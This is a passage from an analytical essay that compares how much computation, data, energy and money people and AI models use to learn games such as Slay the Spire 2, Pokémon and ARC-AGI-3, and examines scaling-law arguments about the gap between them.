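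A fair total also includes tokens used outside the attempt that scored. If six copies of a model each play a game and the developer reports the best result, the total should include the tokens from all six. It should also include tokens used by subagents, which are additional copies that a model starts to work on part of a task. The makers of Schema had a second model replay the games on which the first had done badly, so their total should include both models' tokens. But if copies start from the same text, they can share a cache, and that text counts only once.

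### FLOP and hardware time

Estimating computation from chip time doesn't require knowing a model's size, which developers keep secret, but it usually gives a figure that is much too high. The estimate multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran and by their maximum speed in FLOP/s, so it counts all the arithmetic the chips could have done. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that chips almost never reach their peak numbers on real work.

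Memory is the main reason. When a machine writes text for a single user, it reads each active parameter from memory and uses it for only two operations each time. At one byte per parameter, that is 2 FLOP per byte. The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate can do about 80 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte, so it would spend over 97% of its time waiting for memory. Serving many users together helps because the machine can use each parameter it reads for all of them. In the MLCommons test, the machine produced 61 times as many tokens per second with 1,536 requests as with five.

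NVIDIA's H200 chip does arithmetic no faster than the older H100 but has more and faster memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens in the same time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model uses the same number of FLOP per token on both chips.

Communication between chips also takes time. A model as large as V4-Pro has its experts spread over many chips, so each token's numbers have to travel to the right experts and back. DeepSeek rewrote its software so that the chips calculate for some experts while they send data for others. The new software ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good existing software in general use, with the same number of FLOP per token.

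Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index tries to include these effects when estimating how much work a chip can do running AI agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index in November to compare chips by memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies, NVIDIA's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on this index, although it can do only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Systems that link 72 chips have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of systems that link eight chips of the same generation.

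These are modelled estimates for one kind of work, and another kind would give different ratios. But they show that chip time can be a very misleading measure of computation. If an agent's work takes one hour on a GB300, the index implies that it would take 25 hours on an H100. Multiplying the hours by each chip's maximum speed would then give an estimate ten times larger for the H100, even though the model did the same calculations on both.

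The problem gets worse over time because chips' capacity to run agents is growing faster than their capacity for arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. For comparisons with the brain, it is better to count the FLOP that the model's design requires, because Carlsmith's range also covers only arithmetic.

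## Converting human playing time into a token budget

An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s and a model's FLOP per token are enough to convert a person's playing time into a number of tokens:

equivalent tokens = brain's FLOP/s × seconds of play / model's FLOP per token

Suppose a person plays for 50 hours, or 180,000 seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range, that comes to 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, at two operations per parameter. The person's 50 hours are then worth

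1.8 × 10²⁰ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 9 × 10⁸, or 900 million tokens.

This budget is generous. Each second of play converts to 5,000 tokens, so if the person makes a decision every five seconds, the model gets 25,000 tokens per decision.

The result changes in proportion to the brain estimate and in inverse proportion to the model's computation per token. This table shows the tokens for 50 hours of play, ignoring attention:

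| Model's FLOP per token | Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁵ | Brain at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10¹⁰ (V4-Flash) | 69 million | 6.9 billion | 690 billion |
| 9.8 × 10¹⁰ (V4-Pro) | 18 million | 1.8 billion | 180 billion |
| 2 × 10¹¹ (the example above) | 9 million | 900 million | 90 billion |
| 4 × 10¹¹ (Planned Obsolescence) | 4.5 million | 450 million | 45 billion |
| 1.1 × 10¹² (a very large closed model) | 1.6 million | 160 million | 16 billion |

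The token budget changes by a factor of 10,000 across a row and by a factor of about 40 down a column. For the same FLOP, a smaller model gets more tokens but may learn less from each one, so models given equal FLOP don't necessarily have an equal chance to learn.

Even a known parameter count might not give the right row for a looped model, which sends each token through some of its layers more than once. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls Astra "lightly looped". If Astra had 100 billion active parameters and ran half of them twice, it would need 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and the 50-hour budget would fall from 900 million tokens to 600 million.

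If the model's token count is known, one can turn the formula round and ask how fast the brain would have to be for the two players to tie:

break-even FLOP/s = model's tokens × FLOP per token / seconds of human play

The person used more computation than the model if the brain's true rate is above the break-even rate, and less if it is below. If the break-even rate falls outside the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, every brain estimate within that range gives the same answer about which of them used more.

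### The Slay the Spire 2 forecast

A forecast about the card game Slay the Spire 2 shows why this conversion might be needed. In January 2026, before the game came out, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote that there was about a 20% chance of an AI matching a top player's win rate by the end of the year (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The AI had to use a generic harness and could not be trained on guides to the game or fine-tuned to play it well, but it would get "some time to learn the game just as the human would".

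Cotra scored the forecasts in August, in the Planned Obsolescence post *Hurtling through 2026*, and made the comparison more specific. The human was now a top player who had played for 50 hours, and the AI would get "a comparable amount of time" to learn and practise.

Neither version converts the 50 hours into FLOP. The brain estimate in the August post and the note that compute is probably the fairest basis for comparison both belong to a different forecast, about Pokémon. The notes on Slay the Spire 2 mention only practice time. The January post has a general rule for cases where the AI's budget is unclear, but it sets the budget in money, at roughly what one would have to pay a human for the same task.

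The size of the budget depends heavily on which of these is used. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second and the wage is $30 an hour, which is what Epoch AI paid its board-game players. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and compares AI models, lists Astra at $50 per million output tokens.

| Meaning of "comparable" | Tokens per second of human play | Tokens for 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
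| Same time on the clock | 100 | 18 million |
| Same money, all spent on Astra's output | 167 | 30 million |
| Same FLOP, middle estimate | 5,000 | 900 million |
| Same FLOP, whole brain range | 50–500,000 | 9 million–90 billion |

A top player's time might cost more than $30 an hour, and part of the money would have to be spent on input. Even so, the middle FLOP estimate allows many times more tokens than time or money does. If one game takes a person an hour and a model 600,000 tokens, the money would buy the model 50 games, the same number as the person plays, while the FLOP budget would allow 1,500. A model that matched the top player after 1,500 games would have used the same computation but 30 times the experience, so it would be much less sample-efficient.

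As of August, Cotra did not think an AI had met the forecast. The best evidence at the time came from the AgenticSTS project, whose agents won 6 of 10 games at the easiest difficulty and none of 21 at a setting two steps higher. The agents used a harness that Cotra describes as highly optimised for the game. Cotra thought the agents had probably practised for less time than the human in the forecast, but guessed that more practice wouldn't have raised them to a top player's level.

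In October, Chen reported that Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest difficulty of Slay the Spire 2. (The 20% figure for the best model is from the first game, whose hardest difficulty is tougher.) Astra did much better than the AgenticSTS agents, but its result doesn't settle the matter, because the 95% that top players achieve measures how well they play now, not how well they played after 50 hours. A win rate also doesn't measure what a model would gain from 50 hours of practice, however one defines them. The forecast runs until 31 December 2026.

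The rule against guides is also becoming harder to satisfy. *AgenticSTS* (2026) cites Spire Codex, a community database of the new game's contents, and later models' training data may well include that database. Cotra allowed for this in the January post by proposing a switch to a similarly complicated game with a later release date.

AlphaDefect, a program trained specifically for the game, has come much closer to top human play. Kaneko (2026), in *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生*, reports that it wins about 80% of its games at Ascension 10, long known as the game's highest difficulty, after learning from 14.2 billion decisions. A person who makes a decision every five seconds makes 36,000 in 50 hours, about 400,000 times fewer. AlphaDefect doesn't count towards the forecast, which rules out fine-tuning. *AlphaDefect* (2026) distinguishes such programs from language-model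 agents, for which the game is a test of general ability.

8e9f trained Amber Eye, an engine for the first Slay the Spire, on a desktop computer for a month, or about 2.6 million seconds. It shows that a learner can use about as much computation as a person and still need far more experience. If the desktop had a graphics card like the RTX 4090 and ran it constantly at its top speed of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the training took 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use about as much in 50 hours. The engine played 13.8 million games in training, compared with about 50 for a person in those 50 hours.

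### Ten tokens per second

Another conversion assumes that humans think at about 10 tokens per second, without estimating the brain's computation. People associate this figure with AI 2027, a forecast of how AI might develop. At that rate, 50 hours of play converts to 1.8 million tokens, 500 times fewer than the FLOP conversion gives with middle estimates.

The two conversions conflict only if we assume a token represents the same thing in both. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 10 tokens per second, the brain would use 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ for the model in the example. So the slower rate implies either that a token of human thought requires 500 times as much computation as one of the model's, or that most of the brain's computation isn't needed for the kind of thought a token represents.

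The FLOP formula gives 10 tokens per second only if the brain performs 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a fifth of the low end of Carlsmith's range. The slower rate is closer to a guess at how fast a person could put their thoughts into words if they could write them all down. It was not an estimate of the brain's total computation, so this mismatch doesn't refute it. Byrnes's comparison of a 0.3-second thought to a single pass through GPT-3 implies a similar speed, about three tokens per second.

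If one uses the slower rate of 10 tokens per second, it makes sense to compare it only with what the model writes, including its private reasoning. That rate leaves out what a person takes in from the screen, so counting the model's input would include both seeing and thinking for the model but only thinking for the person.

qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, published figures that allow such a comparison. The blogger had Claude make 2,000 moves in each of two Pokémon games, with the same harness. One was FireRed, which Claude knew well from guides in its training data. The other was a fan-made version with a new story that Claude had not read about.

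| | FireRed | Fan-made version |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need to get as far | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Claude's time | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Tokens that Claude wrote | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Person's tokens, at 10 per second | 90,000–108,000 | 24,000–36,000 |
| Person's tokens, from FLOP (middle estimate) | 45–54 million | 12–18 million |
| Cost of running Claude | $73.50 | $113.44 |

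If a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, Claude used about five times as many tokens as the person would have on FireRed, and 26 to 38 times as many on the unfamiliar version. Under the FLOP conversion, Claude used about 1% of the person's token budget on FireRed and 5% to 8% on the unfamiliar version. The blogger's estimates of human playing time are informal, but no plausible error in them would explain the 500-fold difference between the conversions.

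Under both conversions, Claude needed much more thought to make the same progress in the unfamiliar game. It wrote roughly 190,000 tokens per hour of human play on FireRed and 1.1 million on the fan-made version.

### What the models used

Cotra applies the FLOP comparison to Pokémon. Claude Fable finished FireRed in June after about 50 hours, which Cotra considered close to what a typical ten-year-old would need. Using 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the child and 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for the model, Cotra concludes that Claude seems significantly more efficient at learning the game.

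The post gives no token count. To use as much computation as a child who also played for 50 hours, Fable would have had to process an average of 2,500 tokens per second of play. If it averaged 200, including both the screens and its own text, it used 8% as much computation as the child. At 200 tokens per second, the two would have used equal amounts if the estimate for the brain were lowered to 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the conclusion that Fable used less holds over most of Carlsmith's range but fails near the bottom.

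A run's clock time can be a poor guide to how much computation it used. Claude Opus 4.7 took several months to finish Pokémon Red, over about 112,000 steps. If each step used 2,000 tokens, a guess that covers the screen and the model's reasoning, the run used 224 million tokens, or 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that much computation in 25 hours.

The median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle game lasts 7.4 minutes. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time, enough for a model with 100 billion active parameters to process 2.2 million tokens. The full range of brain estimates gives 22,000 to 220 million tokens.

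ARC Prize has published the cost of Astra's runs but not the number of tokens, so the number has to be estimated from Astra's prices. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, $10 per million new input tokens and $1 per million cached input tokens. Its run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, which scored 98.6%, cost $17,332, or $315 for each of the 55 games.

Assuming ARC Prize paid list prices, that money would have bought 6.3 million output tokens per game or 31.5 million new input tokens. The larger figure is therefore the upper limit on new text per game, counting input and output together.

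The lower limit depends on how often Astra reread old text, because rereading costs money without adding new text. Suppose a game took 300 moves and Astra reread its whole history before each one. A million new tokens would then cost at most $200, with $50 for writing them and $150 for rereading them as the history grew. At that rate, $315 would pay for about 1.6 million new tokens.

Astra therefore probably processed between 1.6 and 31.5 million tokens of new text per game, or 0.7 to 14 times the person's middle budget. This comparison slightly favours the person, because the median includes attempts by people who gave up. If every attempt on the public games lasted 7.4 minutes, the testers spent about 17 minutes for each game finished. That would be equivalent to 5.2 million tokens per solved game, well inside Astra's range.

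The harness affects the token count about as much as some of these assumptions do. On the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total than the standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, Astra cost less to run at maximum effort ($17,332) than with no reasoning ($23,457), perhaps because a model that plans well makes fewer moves and has less to reread. Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same work. Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks.

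Ten playthroughs of the board game in Epoch AI's EBR-bench take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours. Using the middle estimates, that time converts to 360 to 720 million tokens. Epoch AI doesn't publish token totals for the models, but most models reach the 250,000-token compaction limit several times in each playthrough.

To use 360 to 720 million tokens, a model would have to fill a 250,000-token history 144 to 288 times per playthrough, which is too many to call "several". If the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the person's budget falls to 14 to 29 fillings, and at 10¹³ FLOP/s it falls to one to three. The person therefore had more computation than the models unless the brain's computation is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range or the models are much larger than the example.

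This matters for the results that Epoch AI published in July. On middle estimates of the brain's computation, the models that failed to improve had much less computation than people get. But giving them more by letting them play longer didn't help. They made no progress even over 30 playthroughs.

Here are the break-even rates for a model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The Pokémon rows assume that Claude used 2,000 tokens to read each screen, and the last row assumes 4 to 20 fillings per playthrough and 30 hours of human play.

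| Comparison | Model's tokens | Break-even brain rate, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, opening of FireRed | 4.5 million | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Claude, opening of the fan-made version | 4.9 million | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Astra, one ARC-AGI-3 game | 1.6–31.5 million | 7 × 10¹⁴–1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| One model, ten playthroughs of EBR-bench | 10–50 million | 2 × 10¹³–9 × 10¹³ |

Every break-even rate falls between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, so the models used more computation than the people in all four comparisons if the brain runs at 10¹³, and less in all four if it runs at 10¹⁷. The result at 10¹⁷ holds even if the models need 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP per token, which would raise every break-even rate about fivefold. At 10¹⁵, the people used more on EBR-bench, and more on Pokémon unless Claude is very large, but either side could have used more on ARC-AGI-3.

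### What the formula takes for granted

Even these results depend on a brain's FLOP and a model's FLOP being comparable. Carlsmith estimated the rate of computation that would be enough to match a brain, but the formula uses it as the rate at which a person's brain actually computes.

The difference can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for everything a brain can do, but 10¹³ would be enough to play a certain puzzle game as well as a person. Then a model that plays equally well on 1% of the person's budget has used exactly as much computation as the game required. Calling it 100 times more efficient than the brain would be wrong, because nobody has measured how much computation the brain used.

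If a model gets 900 million tokens and still plays worse than a person with 50 hours of practice, a lack of raw arithmetic is probably not the reason, because the budget comes from an estimate of how much computation is enough. The model's algorithm, memory or training is a more likely explanation. The large budgets in the first table are therefore better evidence about models that fail than about models that succeed.

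The budget of 900 million tokens for 50 hours of play counts all of the brain's computation, including what goes to balance, hearing and unrelated thoughts. If only a tenth contributes to play, the budget falls to 90 million tokens. But the total for the model also includes a lot of irrelevant computation, because the model uses every active parameter for every token, and many of those parameters help it with French or chemistry rather than card games.

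It seems fairest to apply the same counting rule to both players. Counting all of their computation makes sense for comparing the resources each had available, while counting only what the game requires makes sense for comparing how much computation the task takes. However, nobody knows how to separate out the computation the game requires, for either a brain or a language model.

Some operations are more useful than others. Sorting a million names by the simple method of comparing every name with every other takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, while a better method takes about 2 × 10⁷. The simple method uses 25,000 times as many operations to produce the same list.

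Counting operations is a good way to compare the efficiency of two programs, because operations can be counted the same way in both. For a brain, the total depends on which details of the neurons one decides to simulate. An estimate could be high because the brain does a lot of useful work, or because the simulation includes a lot of biology that a better program would skip.

Some critics therefore reject FLOP as a common unit. They argue that a brain may not think in a series of small arithmetic steps, and that it would be better to compare the time or energy each system needs to finish a whole task. This avoids guessing what happens inside a neuron, but it does not separate the quality of the algorithm from that of the hardware, which the FLOP comparison was meant to do.

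Even the model's FLOPs aren't all equivalent. The usual count treats a multiplication with one of V4-Pro's half-byte parameters the same as a multiplication with a 32-bit number, although the first takes less circuitry and energy.

**Serial and parallel work.** A model that writes 100 tokens per second takes 104 days to write 900 million tokens. To finish in 50 hours, the developer would have to run 50 copies at once. If each copy plays its own games, the total is 2,500 hours of play. If all the copies work on the same game, they can try different ideas, but they can't complete a plan 50 times faster when each step depends on the last.

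Epoch AI's alternative harness is a small version of this arrangement. It lets one agent assign games to up to four helpers, which can play at the same time and exchange messages. The scored playthroughs stay locked until all the practice games have finished, so they can draw on every helper's experience. Epoch AI built the harness partly because single agents kept trying the same strategies. Running games in parallel saves time, but the FLOP total still has to include every helper and the experience total every game.

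A single copy working for 104 days would instead risk losing information each time its history was compacted. With compaction at 250,000 tokens, 900 million tokens would fill its history 3,600 times. Anything it learned early on would have to be carried through thousands of summaries or saved in its notes. A FLOP budget includes the compute used to process the tokens but doesn't account for information lost in the summaries.

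Carlsmith's range allows for the computation involved in changing synapses, so the total that the FLOP formula converts into tokens includes long-term learning. The model using those tokens normally learns only in context.

One could spend part of the budget training the model during play. If updating the parameters doubled the computation per token, the budget would fall from 900 million tokens to 450 million, but the model could keep what it had learned without notes. The Slay the Spire 2 forecast rules out fine-tuning, so even if a person and a model had equal computation, only the person would be allowed to use it to permanently change how they play.

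### Electricity and pay

Energy and money don't depend on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. ARC Prize used both to compare Astra with its human testers. A tester received $115 for a 90-minute session and tried about nine games, which comes to $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. For energy, ARC Prize assumed that a brain runs on 20 watts and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour:

0.020 kW × 1.5 hours × $0.20 = $0.006 per session, or about 0.067 cents per game.

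Astra's $315 per game is about 25 times what a tester was paid and about 470,000 times the price of the brain's electricity. Some of Astra's other runs cost more, up to $905 per game with the standard harness and no reasoning.

Counting only finished games slightly narrows the gap between Astra's cost and human pay. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as on the public set, each finished game costs about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus. Astra finished nearly all of its games, so it cost roughly nine times as much as a person per finished game.

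The figure of 470,000 is misleading because it compares the electricity for a tester's brain with the full price of a commercial service. The comparison should use Astra's electricity instead. OpenAI hasn't published that figure, but an invented example can show the likely scale. Suppose all of the $315 bought output, so Astra processed 6.3 million tokens at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP each. Suppose also that a chip and its cooling use one kilowatt while doing 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

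| Per game | Person, 10 minutes | Astra | Astra / person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁷ (assumed) | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2 |
| Energy | 12,000 joules | 13 million joules | about 1,000 |
| Electricity | 0.067 cents | 70 cents | about 1,000 |
| Price paid | $12.78 | $315 | 25 |

With these assumptions, Astra looks about half, a thousandth, or a twenty-fifth as efficient as a person on the same game.

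The energy gap is much wider than the FLOP gap because a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, while the chip performs 10¹¹. This 500-fold advantage depends partly on the assumed speed of the brain. If the true figure were 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain's advantage per joule would shrink to fivefold, but Astra would have used 200 times as much computation as the brain instead of twice as much, so the total energy gap would still be about a thousandfold.

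Energy is the safer comparison in that respect, because a brain uses about 20 watts whatever one believes about synapses, and OpenAI could in principle measure Astra's consumption. The main choice is what to include. A brain needs a body, which uses several times as much energy as the brain alone, and a chip needs cooling and a network. Neither including nor excluding these comes close to closing a thousandfold gap.

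The gap is much smaller when measured in money, because human time costs far more than the electricity a brain uses. The tester's fee was about 19,000 times the price of their brain's electricity, and ARC Prize points out that most of the fee pays for their time and willingness to take part. Astra's price in the example is 450 times the price of its electricity. The rest of that price covers chips, buildings and staff, and may include a profit.

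The comparison is similar for the longer play in EBR-bench. At $30 an hour, 20 to 40 hours of human play cost $600 to $1,200 before bonuses, while the energy the brain uses in that time would cost 8 to 16 cents as electricity. The wages would buy 12 to 24 million tokens of Astra's output, but the FLOP conversion allows 360 to 720 million. An experimenter with only that much money to spend would therefore run out when the model had used about a thirtieth of the computation that the middle estimate assigns to the person.

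Prices and electricity use also fall for reasons unrelated to learning, such as competition or better chips. Astra would then finish the same game for less money or electricity, with the same moves, tokens and FLOP.

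## Counting what was learned before the game

All of these totals leave out what the player learned before the first move. By then a ten-year-old has spent ten years seeing, moving and talking, and a language model has finished its training. On middle estimates, the gap between people and models in this earlier learning is thousands of times larger when counted in words than when counted in FLOP.

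### Words heard and tokens trained on

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The human figure takes 100,000 hours, which is about right for 18 years at 15 waking hours a day. The ratio is then 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion, so "close to a million" fits only the largest training sets. (An English word is about 1.3 tokens, which lowers these ratios by about a quarter.)

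Some people also hear and read far more words than others. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that people hear at most about a million words a month and at least a tenth of that. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly another 10 million words a year.

| Person | Words by about age 20 | Ratio to 15 trillion tokens | Ratio to 100 trillion tokens |
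|---|---|---|---|
| Little speech, no reading | 30 million | 500,000 | 3.3 million |
| Patel's estimate | 200 million | 75,000 | 500,000 |
| Much speech, keen reader | 400 million | 38,000 | 250,000 |

Frank points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

These ratios compare how much each learner read, not how much each needed to reach the same ability. A frontier model's training text covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, and no adult knows all of that. Developers also choose the amount of text based on what they can get and afford, so the total, like MuZero's 20 billion frames, doesn't show how much was needed.

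Researchers can also approach the question by training models on as little text as a child gets. Entrants in the BabyLM challenge do this with 10 million or 100 million words. In 2023, Frank wrote that models trained on such amounts could at best produce incoherent completions and showed no in-context learning. So at least part of the gap was real then, although Frank adds that children usually get simpler tests than models do, and more help with them.

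### Do the senses make up the difference?

A child also sees, hears and touches things. Samuel Knoche, who wrote *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, estimates how much a 12-year-old has seen:

1. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits per second for each fibre.
2. The second eye adds only about 20%, because both eyes see mostly the same things. That makes 1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second.
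3. Twelve years contain about 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds, so the total is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.
4. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

By this count, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model. The ratio falls to 4 if each token counts as the 16 bits a computer uses to store it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun assumed 80 bits per second per fibre and counted the second eye in full. With his assumptions, and text still at 16 bits per token, the ratio rises to more than 40.

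Patel discusses the same objection but estimates that all of a person's sensory data by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a frontier training set. At 4 bits per token, Knoche's visual total would be 600 trillion tokens. The estimates differ so much because Knoche counts the signals leaving the eye, which amount to about 3 million tokens per second. Patel's range implies roughly 30 to several hundred tokens per waking second.

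The lower rate seems closer to what a learner could use. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, argues that the raw bit rate means little because most of the input is predictable. Someone looking at a screen receives millions of bits per second and learns very little from most of them. Estimates of an image's content are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

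Patel's main reply is that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same argument about people who are both deaf and blind, and estimates that vision supplies over 99% of the brain's sensory data. Neither gives test scores. Gwern is more cautious, saying that such people do worse on language tasks but that their ability to reason about new problems is often normal.

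The argument is strong against the idea that people are clever because of how many bits they see, but weaker against the idea that physical experience matters, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears things fall. Its strength also depends on how much data the other senses supply. Knoche guesses that they might add a further factor of two, which would still give a blind child about 15 training sets' worth of data. By Byrnes's estimate, the child receives less than a sixth of one training set.

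Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million words. This doesn't follow, because sign languages are full languages, and a child of signing parents can see as much language as other children hear. Frank's lower limit is a better example of intelligence developing with little language.

Results from AI also count somewhat against the sensory explanation. According to Gwern, training on images as well as text has done little to change how fast models improve with more data, and training on robot data has not helped with other tasks. But a child's brain may make better use of the same data than current training methods do.

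Another difference, Frank suggests, is that adults simplify their speech for children and respond to what they say, whereas a model in pre-training reads text that wasn't written for it and can't ask questions. Gwern doubts that this explains much, since children left to choose will watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a computer almost at random. Entrants to the BabyLM challenge who arranged the text from easy to hard also gained little, although ordered text still lacks the responses a child gets in conversation.

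### What evolution could have supplied

People may need less data because evolution did some of the learning for them. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, or one byte for each of its 3 billion base pairs. But each pair has only four possible values and so needs 2 bits, which makes the correct size 750 megabytes, the figure used in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). The smaller size strengthens Patel's argument. DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes up roughly 800 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, about a thousand times as much as the genome. A list of the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, at five bits each, would take up about 60,000 gigabytes.

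So evolution can't have encoded what an adult knows, but it could have encoded general assumptions, which can be very short. Dubey and colleagues' experiments found that players were helped most by assuming that things that look alike behave alike. Frank cites psychologists who think infants start with some knowledge of objects, agents and events. A genome could also specify drives, such as curiosity or fear of pain, and how quickly different parts of the brain learn. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested on Patel's podcast that evolution's most important contribution was the goals that guide the brain's learning.

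An experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a short description can help a language model. They first trained a model on 160 million tokens of moving grid patterns, each made by a simple random rule, and then on ordinary text. The model learned from the text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. Training first on the patterns also helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. A small program can generate such patterns, so a very short description can provide a lot of useful preparation, although a 1.6-fold speedup is tiny compared with a 50,000-fold gap.

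The size of the genome also doesn't measure what it took to find it. Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The typical animal in this sum is a tiny worm. If we counted evolution as part of human learning, the total computation would far exceed that of any training run, but we would then also have to count the evolution and lives of everyone who wrote the models' training text.

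### Is in-context learning the fair counterpart?

Patel's second reply is that even if pre-training makes up for evolution, models still need a lot of data for each skill they add afterwards. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without 100 professors. In one common training method, a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

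Knoche instead compares people with a trained model that learns from its input. A leading model often picks up an unfamiliar notation from one example, and it can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once. Models also learned the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games from their input. On this view, most comparisons are between an experienced person and an untrained network.

The fair comparison depends on how long the learning has to last. For a ten-minute puzzle game, in-context learning is the natural counterpart to human learning, because neither player needs to remember the game next month. A programmer who learns a language remembers it for years, and a model normally keeps a new skill without notes only if training changes its parameters. Patel's evidence for that kind of learning is mostly job advertisements and the billions companies spend on data. That evidence indicates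 how much data companies buy, which may be more than the models need.

In-context learning also doesn't remove the original gap, because models get the ability to learn this way from those trillions of tokens. Counting only what happens during the game leaves out that earlier data, along with the person's 200 million words.

### What a larger model would save

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has more synapses than any current model has parameters. Patel allows 100 trillion synapses against about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. He then argues that size can't explain the gap, using a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to language models of many sizes:

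L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

Training compute is proportional to N × D. At the best split of a fixed budget, moving a little compute from parameters to data changes nothing, which requires

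α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Now let N grow without limit. The parameter term falls to zero, so the data term can grow by the same amount before the loss gets any worse. Writing D′ for the smaller amount of data needed,

B/D′^β = A/N^α + B/D^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Patel's "factor of ~10" is about right. Hoffmann and colleagues found α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives a saving of 8.5 times. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024 to α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which gives a saving of 7.1 times.

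Developers often train a model on more data than the best split would use, because a smaller model costs less to run. An unlimited number of parameters then saves more data. These figures use the corrected constants:

| Starting point | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|
| Best split of the compute | 7 times |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 11 times |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | about 170 times |

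A model with 150 trillion parameters, about one per synapse in Knoche's count, would get most of the saving for the larger Llama, about 9 times. All of these figures are far below 50,000.

The formula describes one way of training one type of network on web text, and nobody has tested it with hundreds of trillions of parameters and as few words as a child encounters. It assumes that a model is trained on each text once. Repeating a text up to four times works almost as well as using fresh text, which by itself could reduce the amount of text needed by nearly a factor of four. Gwern objects that Hoffmann and colleagues were looking for the best use of compute, so their formula doesn't limit what other methods could achieve with little data. For example, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training enormous models on small, carefully chosen data sets, with unusually large changes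 to the parameters at each step. The proposal is speculative, but Gwern's objection is sound. Patel's calculation shows that enlarging today's models won't close the gap, but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant.

Loss is also a strange measure for comparing people with models. For 200 million words, or about 270 million tokens, and unlimited parameters, the corrected formula predicts the same loss as for a model with about 75 million parameters trained on about 2 billion tokens. That model would be far smaller than the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. People seem to be worse than GPT-2 at guessing the next token, as Gwern notes, so their loss may be no lower than the formula predicts. Their advantage is in what they can do after reading so little, such as reasoning about a new game, and the formula doesn't measure that.

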